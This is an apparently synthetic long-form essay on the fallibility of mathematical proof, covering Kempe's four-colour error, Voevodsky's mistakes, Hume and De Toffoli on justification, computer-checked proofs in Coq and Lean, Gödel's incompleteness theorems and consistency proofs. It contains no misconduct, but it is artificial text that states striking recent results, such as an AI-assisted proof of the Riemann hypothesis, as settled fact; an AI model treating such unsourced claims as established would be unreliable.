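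If two laboratories test Pólya's conjecture at 906,150,257 and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, because the correct answer does not depend on when or where the calculation is done. Two ornithologists who report swans of different colours, however, can both be right.

A calculated counterexample is a proof, although people may have only observational grounds for believing that the calculation was done correctly. This is a good reason to repeat long calculations on different machines, but it does not make arithmetic an empirical study of machines. Because a counterexample is a proof, calculation can easily refute a conjecture but cannot refute a theorem. If a calculation conflicted with a theorem, either the calculation or the theorem's proof would contain a mistake, or the axioms would be inconsistent.

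## What follows when an accepted proof turns out to be wrong

Mathematicians sometimes accept a faulty proof, and it can take them years to notice. A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, but people can misjudge whether a proof is correct. When someone finds a mistake in an accepted proof, the supposed theorem may be false, or it may be true but unproved.

### Kempe and the four colours

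In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a former student of De Morgan, was colouring a map of the English counties. He needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours, and he asked whether four are enough for every map. (Regions that meet only at a point do not count as neighbours.) The conjecture that they are has the same form as Goldbach's. A single map that needed five colours would refute it, and trying every way of colouring a map shows how many colours it needs.

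Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. Wilson (2016) explains it in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Euler's formula implies that some country X on this map has at most five neighbours. The map without X has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe tried to show that one of the four can always be made available for X, which would contradict the assumption that the map needs five.

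If X has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is already free. Suppose it has four, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in that order around it. We start at the red neighbour and mark every country we can reach by passing only through red and green countries.

- If the green neighbour is not among the marked countries, exchange red and green in all of them. The red neighbour turns green, and X can be red.
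- If the green neighbour is among them, a chain of red and green countries forms a closed ring with X. The yellow neighbour is on one side of this ring and the blue neighbour is on the other, so no chain of yellow and blue countries can connect them. Exchange yellow and blue in the countries that such chains connect to the yellow neighbour. It turns blue, and X can be yellow.

This part of the argument is correct. If X has five neighbours, one colour, say blue, may appear twice among them. Kempe made two exchanges, one to recolour each blue neighbour. Either exchange works by itself, but the first can recolour some countries in the ring that was supposed to contain the second, and then the second may not free a colour for X.

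According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, Kempe received great acclaim for the proof and became a Fellow of the Royal Society. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the two exchanges fail. He called the aim of his paper "rather destructive than constructive". Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it.

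Heawood's map refuted the claim that one can always make both of Kempe's colour exchanges. It did not refute the four-colour conjecture, because one can still colour the map with four colours in another way. Heawood used what remained of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough, but nobody knew for the next 86 years whether four colours were.

### A false result that lasted 24 years

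Kempe's conclusion happened to be true, but Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, once published a false one. As Voevodsky (2014) recounted in his lecture *Univalent Foundations*, he and Mikhail Kapranov claimed in 1989 to have proved that a certain kind of algebraic structure can represent every shape, if we ignore differences that stretching and bending can remove. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that this was impossible, because such structures cannot represent even the surface of a ball.

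Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other it did not apply. Nautilus reports that Voevodsky went through the details for years without making much progress. He remained sure of the result until the autumn of 2013.

Voevodsky gave two reasons why the mistake lasted so long. Simpson had not shown where the 1989 proof went wrong, so the error could have been in Simpson's argument instead. Mathematicians also rely on one another's reputations. Others stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge it.

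The two arguments could not both be correct unless the axioms of mathematics were inconsistent. Someone who knew only that they conflicted could not tell which one to reject, just as a physicist who knows only that a prediction failed cannot tell whether to blame the law or the instrument. The physicist may need another experiment to find out, but here checking every step of both written arguments would have been enough to find the fault.

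So the published statement was false, and so was at least one step of its proof. Strictly, it was never a theorem, because a theorem has a proof and this statement had only a text that people mistook for one. People can check the steps of a proof without knowing whether its conclusion is true, so denying that the statement was a theorem differs from refusing to call a black bird a swan, though the two may sound alike. Kempe's attempted proof failed the same check as Voevodsky's, although its conclusion, that four colours are enough, is true.

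Voevodsky found another of his own mistakes in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The mistake was in the proof of an important lemma (a result used mainly to prove others) in a paper from 1992–93. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars without noticing it. Voevodsky could not save the lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was sufficient for every application. He concluded that a trusted author's technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" when it resembles arguments known to be correct.

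### Hume on long sums

David Hume had drawn a more general conclusion in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people can make mistakes in applying them. A careful reasoner must therefore consider how often he has been wrong in the past, and can judge only how probable it is that he is right. Hume concluded that all knowledge therefore turns into probability.

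His example was bookkeeping. Merchants have their accounts checked because no merchant fully trusts a long column of figures. But a long sum consists of short ones and would be completely certain if each of them were, so the short sums can't all be completely certain either. For example, if a clerk gets each addition right 99.99% of the time, the chance of getting a thousand right in a row is only about 90%.

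Hume then applied the same argument to the clerk's estimate of his own reliability. That estimate may also be wrong, so the clerk must correct it, and then correct the correction. Hume thought each correction would lower the clerk's confidence until none was left, although people naturally stop long before that. He was wrong that each correction must lower confidence, because doubts about an estimate don't always move it in the same direction. If the clerk thinks his error rate is 1%, but that it could equally well be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average is still 1%.

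Without that step, Hume's argument is a sensible account of how much to trust a proof. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, quotes Hume's remark that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over a proof, grows more when his friends approve of it, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees.

One can calculate how much a check should help. Suppose that 1% of the proofs that people submit to a journal contain a serious error, and that a referee catches 80% of these errors and never objects to a sound proof. Of 100,000 proofs, 1,000 are faulty. The referee rejects 800 of them and passes the other 200, together with the 99,000 sound ones. The chance that a proof which has passed is faulty is therefore

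200 / 99,200, or about 0.2%.

A second referee who is just as good would leave 40 faulty proofs, or about 0.04%, but only if the two are independent. If they tend to overlook the same mistakes, the second adds little. De Toffoli thinks that independence is far-fetched in practice, and the seminars on Voevodsky's paper suggest one reason, which is that readers who trust the author may all skip the same lemma.

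The 0.2% is the chance that the proof is faulty. A faulty proof can still have a true conclusion, as Kempe's did, and if half of faulty proofs do, the chance that the theorem is false is only 0.1%. Both figures describe how much a reader knows about a particular text, not any uncertainty in whether the conclusion follows from the axioms.

### Justified and wrong

The usual view is that only a proof entitles a mathematician to believe a theorem, even if nobody can be completely sure of having one. De Toffoli objects that this makes careful people who were misled no better than careless ones. Max Dehn, for example, had done what a good mathematician should when he published a proof of a lemma in topology in 1910. Others used the result until 1929, when Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the proof. A correct proof appeared only in 1957.

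De Toffoli therefore introduces the "simil-proof", an argument that suitably trained people could follow and check, that some people have checked and accepted, and that meets the standards of the mathematicians it is addressed to. A belief in a theorem is "mathematically justified" if the believer has a simil-proof and can defend it. On this account, Dehn was justified before 1929, and Kempe before 1890.

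Even a mathematician who is usually right needs to give arguments that others can check. De Toffoli imagines a mathematician, Gianna, whose hunches are extremely reliable but who cannot give arguments for them. When Gianna is wrong, neither she nor anyone else can find out by examining her reasons. Kempe's argument was wrong too, but he had written it down, so Heawood could find the bad step.

The definition is harder to apply to Voevodsky after 1998. He still had an argument that experts had accepted and a reply to a similar objection, but he could not say what was wrong with Simpson's argument. De Toffoli requires people to be able to answer challenges appropriately. By that standard, Voevodsky's justification was at best weaker than before, though he was no less confident.

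None of this makes theorems less secure. De Toffoli accepts that a correct proof entails its conclusion. She argues only that people need a standard they can meet when they cannot be certain a proof is correct. Her view that mathematicians are fallible is compatible with Popper's claim that no observation contradicts a theorem.

### Could anything convince you that 2 + 2 = 3?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in a 2007 essay, *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, that even very simple sums are not exempt from these doubts. A reader had written that his belief in 2 + 2 = 4 was unconditional, since he could not conceive of a situation that would make it false. Yudkowsky could not conceive of one either, but he could easily imagine a situation that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3.

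In the story, Yudkowsky puts two earplugs next to two others one morning and sees three, although none has disappeared. When he pictures two things and two more, he gets three again. His calculator and Google give the same answer. He remembers that the answer used to be four, but decides that his memory is wrong, perhaps because a sneeze has damaged his brain. He points out that the same kinds of evidence convince him in real life that 2 + 2 = 4.

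The earplugs alone would not be enough. Ayer would have looked for a missing earplug or a miscount, and so would anyone who could still work out that the answer was 4. The story depends on the man being unable to work it out. By the axioms for addition, 2 + 2 is the successor of 3. If it were 3, then 3 and 2 would have the same successor and would therefore be equal. By the same reasoning, 2 would equal 1 and 1 would equal 0, but 0 is not the successor of any number. The man must either overlook this contradiction or find that he can no longer follow the argument.

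A man with a damaged brain can respond quite reasonably to what he seems to see and calculate, and still arrive at a false belief. Some readers replied that such a man has not been convinced by evidence at all, but this overlooks how reasonable his response is. Yudkowsky separated facts from beliefs in the same way when he wrote that "unconditional facts are not the same as unconditional beliefs".

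In another essay, on the website Read the Sequences, he went further and argued that people who work out by pure thought that 1 + 1 = 2 are in effect observing their own brains, and could learn the same thing by watching someone else's brain do the sum. If he is right, all evidence for arithmetic is evidence about a physical object.

If a thermometer turns out to be broken, people learn something about the thermometer, not about the weather. A brain or a calculator is also a physical object, and it provides evidence about a sum only as long as it adds correctly. In Yudkowsky's story, the man's senses, imagination and calculator have all become unreliable. He takes their agreement as evidence about arithmetic, but it would be evidence that something had gone badly wrong with him or his surroundings. So experience could make someone give up 2 + 2 = 4 without showing that it was false.

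### A proof too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, following the same plan as Kempe. Kempe had listed small arrangements of countries such that every map contains at least one of them, and had tried to show that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. His argument failed for one of these, the country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that arrangement with a great many larger ones.

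Appel and Haken's first version had 1,936 arrangements, and the version published in 1977 had 1,482. For each one, a computer had to check that every colouring of the surrounding ring of countries either extends to the arrangement or can be changed into one that does by swapping colours, or use a shortcut that requires fewer colourings. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The computers ran for about 1,200 hours, and Appel and Haken estimated that checking one of the harder arrangements by hand would take a person five years.

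Appel and Haken did the other half of the work by hand, using 487 rules and going through about 10,000 cases to show that every map contains one of the arrangements. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints. She corrected all but about 50 herself, and the rest took five days to fix. The easy repairs reassured Haken, because a faulty arrangement could nearly always be replaced by others.

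Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem. One head of department would not let the two meet his graduate students. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to check the proof in the 1990s, they gave up after a week and wrote their own, with 633 arrangements and 32 rules. They had worried most about the part Appel and Haken did by hand, so they used a computer for that as well.

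### Did the computer make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had changed the nature of mathematics. A traditional proof contains everything a reader needs to be convinced, but nobody could check all of this one by hand. Accepting it also required assuming that the computer and its program were reliable, which people knew only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that the use of computers "introduces empirical experiments into mathematics" (quoted in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*).

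If Tymoczko's argument is right, it seems to apply to more than computer proofs. Someone who reads a 200-page proof has to trust their eyesight, their notes and their memory of page 10. Some critics concluded that much of traditional mathematics is also empirical by his standard.

Tyler Burge drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that memory does not contribute a premise to a proof. For a reader on page 200, memory keeps line 12 available, together with whatever justified it. The reader does not reason "I seem to remember line 12, my memory is usually reliable, so line 12 is probably true." Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that Burge called such processes "purely preservative" and thought that learning from other people can work in the same way. In 1998 Burge extended the idea to computers, claiming that people may accept an intelligible result from a machine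 that carries out ordinary mathematical reasoning, unless they have a reason for doubt, and need not first establish that its circuits work.

This is convincing about memory, since the reader did once understand line 12. It is less convincing about the four-colour theorem, because no person had checked all the arrangements, so the computer had no earlier human justification to preserve. Burge has to say that the machine's calculation can itself provide justification. De Toffoli regards this part of his view as more controversial.

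Even if Tymoczko was right, his conclusion was about how people know the theorem. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out in 1970 that someone can learn from a computer that a large number is prime. Their reasons then include beliefs about how the machine works, but the number is necessarily prime. In the same way, a faulty computer might have led people to believe the four-colour theorem for bad reasons. Discovering the fault would have removed those reasons without producing a map that needs five colours.

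### What a proof assistant checks

Running the program again is not a good way to settle such doubts. As Gonthier pointed out in *Formal Proof*, the most common cause of computer error is a mistake by the programmer, and the program will repeat it every time. In 2000 he set out to prove part of Robertson's program correct, using a proof assistant called Coq. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do. The only solution was to formalise the whole proof of the theorem, which he finished by 2005 in about 60,000 lines.

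Lean, which many mathematicians now use, works in a similar way. The user writes definitions, a statement and the main steps of a proof. Lean's automatic tools fill in the smaller steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks the complete proof against fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, so it does not matter if the tools are unreliable or if the main steps came from a careless student or an AI model.

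Formal checking often turns up gaps in published proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people found several gaps when they formalised the four-colour theorem, and others in well-known theorems of topology and group theory, and that they filled them all. The encyclopedia also mentions the philosopher Don Fallis's claim that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing steps that nobody has worked through.

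The kernel itself could contain an error. Coq's developers keep a public list of past errors in its kernel, some of which allowed users to prove a contradiction. But the same kernel checks many proofs, so people have many chances to notice a fault, and they can also run the proof through an independently written checker. A hardware fault is unlikely to recur in the same way on a different machine. These reasons for trusting the result are empirical, as Tymoczko would have said, but they are much better than any that people had in 1976.

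They are also most of what people have for the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof Alpöge found with Claude has no version for human readers. De Toffoli allows a proof to be so long that only a community could check it, and mathematicians could divide this one among themselves, but for now people are relying on the kernel.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who forgets this may wrongly believe they have proved something about ordinary subtraction. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is manageable for the four-colour theorem. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier put the part that needs human review at 0.2% of the whole, and Steinberger, in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009),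 likewise advised readers to check the definitions and not the 60,000 lines.

Even a careful reader can miss a mismatch if the original question was badly worded. Paul Erdős and three colleagues asked when every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. For example, 23 is 9 + 7 + 4 + 3. In the difficult version of the problem, 1 does not count as a power. Erdős left this condition out when he repeated the question elsewhere. Without it, 6 can also be written as 4 + 1 + 1, because 1 is both 3⁰ and 7⁰, and the problem becomes much easier.

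In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of the question to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted, and at first it seemed to have solved an open problem. Other mathematicians then compared the formal statement with the earlier paper and noticed the missing condition. The proof was correct, but it did not answer the difficult question.

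## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems change

A proof checker such as Lean guarantees at most that a theorem follows from the axioms. If the axioms were inconsistent, it would also accept a proof of 0 = 1. In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to rule this out by proving, with only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems that ended most people's hopes of such a proof.

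Both theorems apply to formal systems that are consistent, have axioms a machine can recognise, and contain enough arithmetic. The basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem. The second also needs some induction, and Peano arithmetic has more than enough.

- **First theorem:** there is a statement about natural numbers that has neither a proof nor a refutation in the system (a refutation is a proof of its negation).
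- **Second theorem:** the system contains no proof that it is consistent.

Gödel's own version of the first theorem assumed slightly more than consistency, until J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

The other conditions matter too. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that if we leave multiplication out of Peano arithmetic, the axioms prove or disprove every statement we can still express. We could also achieve this with multiplication included by adopting every true statement about the natural numbers as an axiom, but then no algorithm could always determine whether a statement was an axiom.

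### A true statement with no proof

Gödel first turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose we give each symbol a two-digit code, such as 11 for 0, 12 for S, 13 for the equals sign, and 15 and 16 for the brackets. Then "S(0) = S(0)" becomes the number 121511161312151116. A proof is a list of statements, so we can code it as one long number, with 99 between the statements. Gödel used a different code, but any code that a machine can reverse would work.

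Checking whether one number codes a proof of the statement coded by another is then a matter of arithmetic. A machine can do this for any two numbers, and we can write out its calculation as a proof in the system.

Gödel then constructed a statement that refers to itself:

1. Every condition on a number, such as "*x* is prime", has a code.
2. Let F be the condition "No number codes a proof of the statement we get by applying the condition with code *x* to *x* itself."
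3. F is a condition too, so it has a code. Call it *f*.
4. Let G be the statement we get by applying F to *f*. It means that no number codes a proof of the statement we get by applying the condition with code *f* to *f*. That statement is G.

So G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G. Now suppose that the system is consistent.

1. If G had a proof, some number *p* would code it, and a calculation would prove in the system that *p* codes a proof of G. But G implies that *p* does not. The system would be inconsistent, so G has no proof.
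2. Therefore 0 does not code a proof of G, and neither does 1 or any other number. This is what G means, so G is true.
3. For each number, a calculation proves this in the system. The system therefore contains a proof of every instance of G, but no proof of G.

G has the same logical form as Goldbach's conjecture. A computer could test G on one number after another forever without finding a counterexample, because there is none.

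The basic axioms prove each instance of 0 + *x* = *x*, and adding induction lets us prove it for every *x*. Induction does not let us prove G, because Peano arithmetic has induction only for properties that its language can express. All of its axioms also hold in some larger collection containing a stray that behaves as if it coded a proof of G, so G is false in that collection. But the stray is not a natural number, and nobody could decode it into a proof.

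Since G has no proof in Peano arithmetic, we can add its negation as a new axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that some number codes a Peano proof of G. This theorem is false, but no calculation will contradict it. Someone who accepts it can always reply that the right number is larger than any yet tried, as Popper's believer can about the ceremony that summons the devil. So a consistent system can have a false theorem about the natural numbers that no calculation refutes.

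### When "undecidable" means "true"

Suppose a theorem makes a claim about every natural number, and calculation can decide each case. If the theorem is false, some number is a counterexample, and calculating that case would contradict the theorem. If a statement of this kind has neither a proof nor a refutation in Peano arithmetic, it is true, because a counterexample would refute it.

1. Suppose that the statement is false.
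2. Then it fails for some number *k*.
3. A finite calculation shows that it fails for *k*.
4. We can write out that calculation as a proof in Peano arithmetic, so the statement has a refutation there.

Every false statement of this kind therefore has a refutation, so one without a refutation must be true. For example, a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot decide Legendre's conjecture would also prove the conjecture, which is that there is always a prime between consecutive squares. Such a proof would need assumptions beyond Peano arithmetic, because otherwise the conjecture would be provable in Peano arithmetic.

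The argument does not work for the twin prime conjecture, because no single calculation could refute it. It also fails for the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, but these results do not establish that it is true.

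### What incompleteness leaves alone

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about statements that have no proof in a particular system. Euclid's theorem on primes has a proof, and Gödel's argument does not affect any step of it. A system that leaves some true statements unproved can still be right about every statement it proves. The theorem therefore does not support the claims people sometimes make that Gödel proved mathematics to be uncertain or that nobody can trust a proof after him.

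G can still be proved if we assume that the system is consistent, as we did above. If we add this assumption to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, G becomes a theorem. The larger system then has its own unprovable statement, and adding another axiom will again leave some statement unprovable.

### What the second theorem changes

In Gödel's code, the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent becomes "For every number *n*, *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1." Logicians call this statement Con(PA). It is a checkable universal statement, so one derivation of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic would refute it.

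The second theorem follows from the first. Our argument that G is true if the system is consistent used only elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, and we can carry it out in Peano arithmetic. The system therefore contains a proof of "If Con(PA), then G." If it also contained a proof of Con(PA), it would contain a proof of G, and we have seen that it does not.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency. Chow (2018) makes this point in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* and adds that every consistency proof has to assume something, which people knew before Gödel.

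The theorem was a much greater problem for Hilbert. The elementary reasoning he wanted to use appears to be part of Peano arithmetic. If all of Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, a part of it cannot do so either, let alone prove the consistency of set theory. In *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*, Paseau argues that part of Hilbert's plan survives, because people can still treat abstract mathematics as a tool for reaching elementary results if they accept evidence short of proof that it is consistent.

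For any number *n*, Peano arithmetic also contains a proof that no derivation of a contradiction is shorter than *n* symbols. Chow reports a result of Pavel Pudlák that the length of these proofs grows only like a fixed power of *n*, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially. The proofs would do little to reassure someone who doubts the Peano axioms, since they rely on the same axioms.

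### Machines that look for a contradiction

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It has a finite number of states, and its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. We can design one that derives every theorem of a formal system in turn and halts if it reaches 0 = 1. If the system is consistent, the machine never halts, and the system contains no proof that it never halts.

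*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a Turing machine with 7,910 states and two symbols. If ZFC, the standard system of set theory, is consistent, it contains no proof that this machine runs for ever.

Their machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs whose nodes are sets of fractions, which takes fewer states than searching for a contradiction in ZFC. The logician Harvey Friedman found that this statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a system that adds assumptions about very large infinite sets to ZFC. The machine halts if and only if SRP is inconsistent, so ZFC might still be consistent even if the machine halted. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has not published a proof of the equivalence.

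Later machines search directly for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice and is consistent if and only if ZFC is. The smallest known machine had 432 states until October 2026, when the record was broken four times in eleven days, partly with the help of AI models. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the current smallest, which has 215 states, and Claude helped write a proof for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

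theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that on 16 November someone used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, another system of set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is weaker than ZF in the sense that ZF can prove it consistent, so this machine does not replace the one with 215 states. It does show that 192 states are enough for a machine whose halting Peano arithmetic cannot decide, whereas the smallest known machine built specifically for that theory has 372.

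Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. We know from the proof found in November 2026 that it will never halt.

Watching a machine run can in principle show that it will run for ever, though it usually doesn't. Let BB(*n*) be the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. For example, BB(5) is 47,176,870. If we knew BB(215) and saw that Reshetnikov's machine was still running after that many steps, this finite observation would verify the universal claim that ZF is consistent.

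But if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215), because a proof of that value would let it prove its own consistency by the same argument. Nobody could run the test in practice either, since Yedidia and Aaronson note that even BB(6) has more than 36,000 digits.

### Nelson's proof that arithmetic is inconsistent

In September 2011 Nelson, who doubted induction, announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, and even a small part of it, is inconsistent. His argument used a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of numbers, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints a given number. Chaitin showed that for every consistent system there is a limit *L* such that the system can never prove that a particular number has complexity greater than *L*, although nearly all numbers do.

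To see why, imagine a program that checks one possible proof after another until it finds a proof that some number has a complexity above *L*, and then prints that number. The program must include a proof checker for the system, but if *L* is large enough, the whole program is still shorter than *L*. If it found such a proof, it would print a number that, according to the proof, only a program longer than *L* can print. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof.

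By the second theorem, Nelson could not prove in the system that all of it was consistent. He relied instead on the consistency of restricted parts, each of which allowed proofs only up to some level of complication, and worked through an enormous number of levels. Terence Tao objected that this does not work, whichever proofs the program accepts:

- If it accepts all proofs, it may stop at a short but very complicated one, far above the level whose consistency Nelson could use.
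- If it accepts only proofs up to a certain level, it has to contain a description of that level. Nelson needed at least 2^(*L* + 1) levels, and there are not that many descriptions of length *L* or less. For some levels the program must therefore be longer than *L*, and the contradiction disappears.

The discussion took place in the comments under Baez's article about the announcement. Nelson first replied that Tao had misunderstood the proof. Tao explained the point again, and on 1 October, four days after the article appeared, Nelson answered, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong." In *inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Nelson (2011) also credited Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently.

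Hardly any mathematicians expected Nelson to be right, but they checked whether he had derived a contradiction in arithmetic, because they knew that one would refute the claim that arithmetic is consistent. Nobody replied that such a contradiction was impossible by definition.

### Gentzen's consistency proof

Nelson ended the message by saying that the consistency of Peano arithmetic "remains an open problem". By ordinary standards, it has long been a theorem. The easiest proof is that the Peano axioms are true of the natural numbers, and true axioms do not imply a contradiction. We can write this proof in ZFC or in a much weaker set theory. It will satisfy anyone who thinks that every statement of arithmetic is either true or false of the natural numbers. But someone who worries about infinite sets may object that the proof assumes that one exists.

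The German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a more cautious proof in 1936. Chow presents it as a game in which one player defends a statement against an opponent. The defender chooses a number for every "there is" in the statement, and the opponent chooses one for every "for all". The defender wins by reaching a true statement about particular numbers. For example, if the statement is "For all *x* there is a *y* greater than *x*" and the opponent chooses 7, the defender can choose 8 and win with "8 is greater than 7". The defender may also go back to an earlier choice and try another number.

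Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in Peano arithmetic into a winning strategy for its conclusion. The statement 0 = 1 has no winning strategy, because it is false and leaves nothing to choose, so it has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

For this to work, the strategies must lead to a win after finitely many moves. For example, a game might start with a purse of gold and silver coins. At each move you either spend a silver coin or change a gold coin into as many silver coins as you like. You can make the game last as long as you want, but you can change each gold coin only once, and after the last change you have only finitely many silver coins. The purse will eventually be empty, although nobody can say in advance when.

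Gentzen needed the same result for purses with infinitely many kinds of coin, where you can change any coin into any finite number of lower ones. Each coin's rank is itself given by a purse of simpler coins, whose ranks are given by still simpler purses, and so on down to the empty purse. His proof assumes that if a machine keeps making such changes according to a fixed rule, the money always runs out. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any fixed limit on how deeply the purses are nested, but not for all purses at once.

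The rest of the proof requires only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that does not mention infinite sets. Baez pointed out that this system combined with the assumption about purses is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic. So Gentzen did not just assume all of Peano arithmetic plus something more. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, Gentzen's assumptions would be inconsistent too.

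In a 2010 lecture, Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that someone would find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and he complained that Gentzen's assumption was supported only by seeming self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen argued for it by induction, in a way that mathematicians accept everywhere else. Chow can make sense of the complaint only as a demand for a consistency proof in a strictly weaker system, which Gödel showed is impossible.

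The doubts are also hard to confine to logic. Friedman announced a proof that if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, then so is a very weak system combined with a standard theorem of analysis. The theorem is that any infinite sequence of fractions between fixed bounds has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Chow is right that someone who rejects all these proofs has to reject a good deal of ordinary mathematics as well, which Nelson was willing to do.

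### Gödel's case for evidence short of proof

In his Gibbs Lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, Gödel observed that nobody can consistently claim to see that all the axioms of some system are correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which is a mathematical fact that does not follow from them. Gödel did not conclude that mathematicians should give up on questions their axioms leave open.

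In the same lecture, Gödel argued that if mathematics describes an objective world, as physics does, there is no reason to forbid inductive methods in mathematics. People had once tried to derive all of science from definitions by strict proof. Gödel suggested that insisting on proof as the only method might be as wrong in mathematics as it had been in physics.

The conclusion does not depend on the controversial premise about an objective world. Someone who believes, as Field does, that numbers do not exist can still wonder whether a machine will halt, and can treat a long run of calculated cases as some evidence.

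In *Russell's mathematical logic* (1944), Gödel had already explained how to judge new axioms. He took up Russell's comparison of axioms with the laws of physics and thought later developments had largely justified it. If mathematics is consistent, some problems about whole numbers cannot be solved without assumptions that go beyond arithmetic, and these assumptions need not be self-evident.

Gödel developed the idea in a 1947 paper on the continuum problem. He argued that even an axiom nobody finds obvious might have so many verifiable consequences, and help solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it as physicists accept a well-established theory. He called a consequence "verifiable" if mathematicians can also prove it without the new axiom, though perhaps with much more difficulty.

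He gave the example of the real numbers. Mathematicians had used them to prove theorems about whole numbers, and had later confirmed those theorems by elementary means. The prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to a given number, soon became another example. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin had proved it in 1896 using complex numbers, and in 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs that did not use them.

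Gödel's axioms are open to refutation by other mathematics, as Lakatos later argued, because a false consequence would count against the theory that implied it.

This method does not help much with the continuum hypothesis. Gödel expected new axioms to refute it, but some candidate axioms imply it and others imply its negation, and no calculation about whole numbers can directly decide between them.

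Consistency is a better subject for inductive evidence, because it is a universal statement whose instances can be checked. Mathematicians have worked in ZF and similar systems for about a century without finding a contradiction. The number of proofs alone is weak evidence, since the shortest contradiction could be longer than anything people have written, just as the first exception to Pólya's conjecture was larger than any number people had checked by hand. But people have also deliberately looked for contradictions where they seemed most likely, in the kinds of sets that led to a contradiction in Frege's system. Frege's system lasted only nine years after he published its first volume.

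Gödel also used the second theorem to argue against the view that mathematics consists of linguistic conventions and has no content. Kennedy (2025) describes the argument in *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*. Someone who holds this view has to know that the conventions do not imply any statement of fact. Inconsistent conventions would imply every such statement, including that it is raining in Vienna. So they need to know that the conventions are consistent, and proving this requires mathematics that goes beyond the conventions.

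Gödel noticed that one could avoid the problem by basing the belief in consistency on empirical induction, though he did not recommend it. This would put a follower of Ayer in the odd position of relying on experience alone to justify the belief that mathematics has no empirical content.

### Would a contradiction be an empirical refutation?

If someone published a derivation of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms and every proof checker accepted it, the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent would be false. Would an observation have refuted that claim?

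A Popperian would say no, because the derivation itself refutes the claim, whether or not anyone has written it down. The report that a program accepted the derivation is only evidence, as is the printout of Lander and Parkin's fifth powers.

One could object that a derivation is a row of marks on paper, which anyone can observe. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, nobody will ever produce a row of marks that follows the rules and ends in "0 = 1". This prediction seems as testable as the one about apples in a basket. When the rabbits multiplied, we could attribute the unexpected count to their breeding and keep the arithmetic. If someone derived "0 = 1", we would have no similar explanation once we had checked the marks, because the marks would be the derivation itself.

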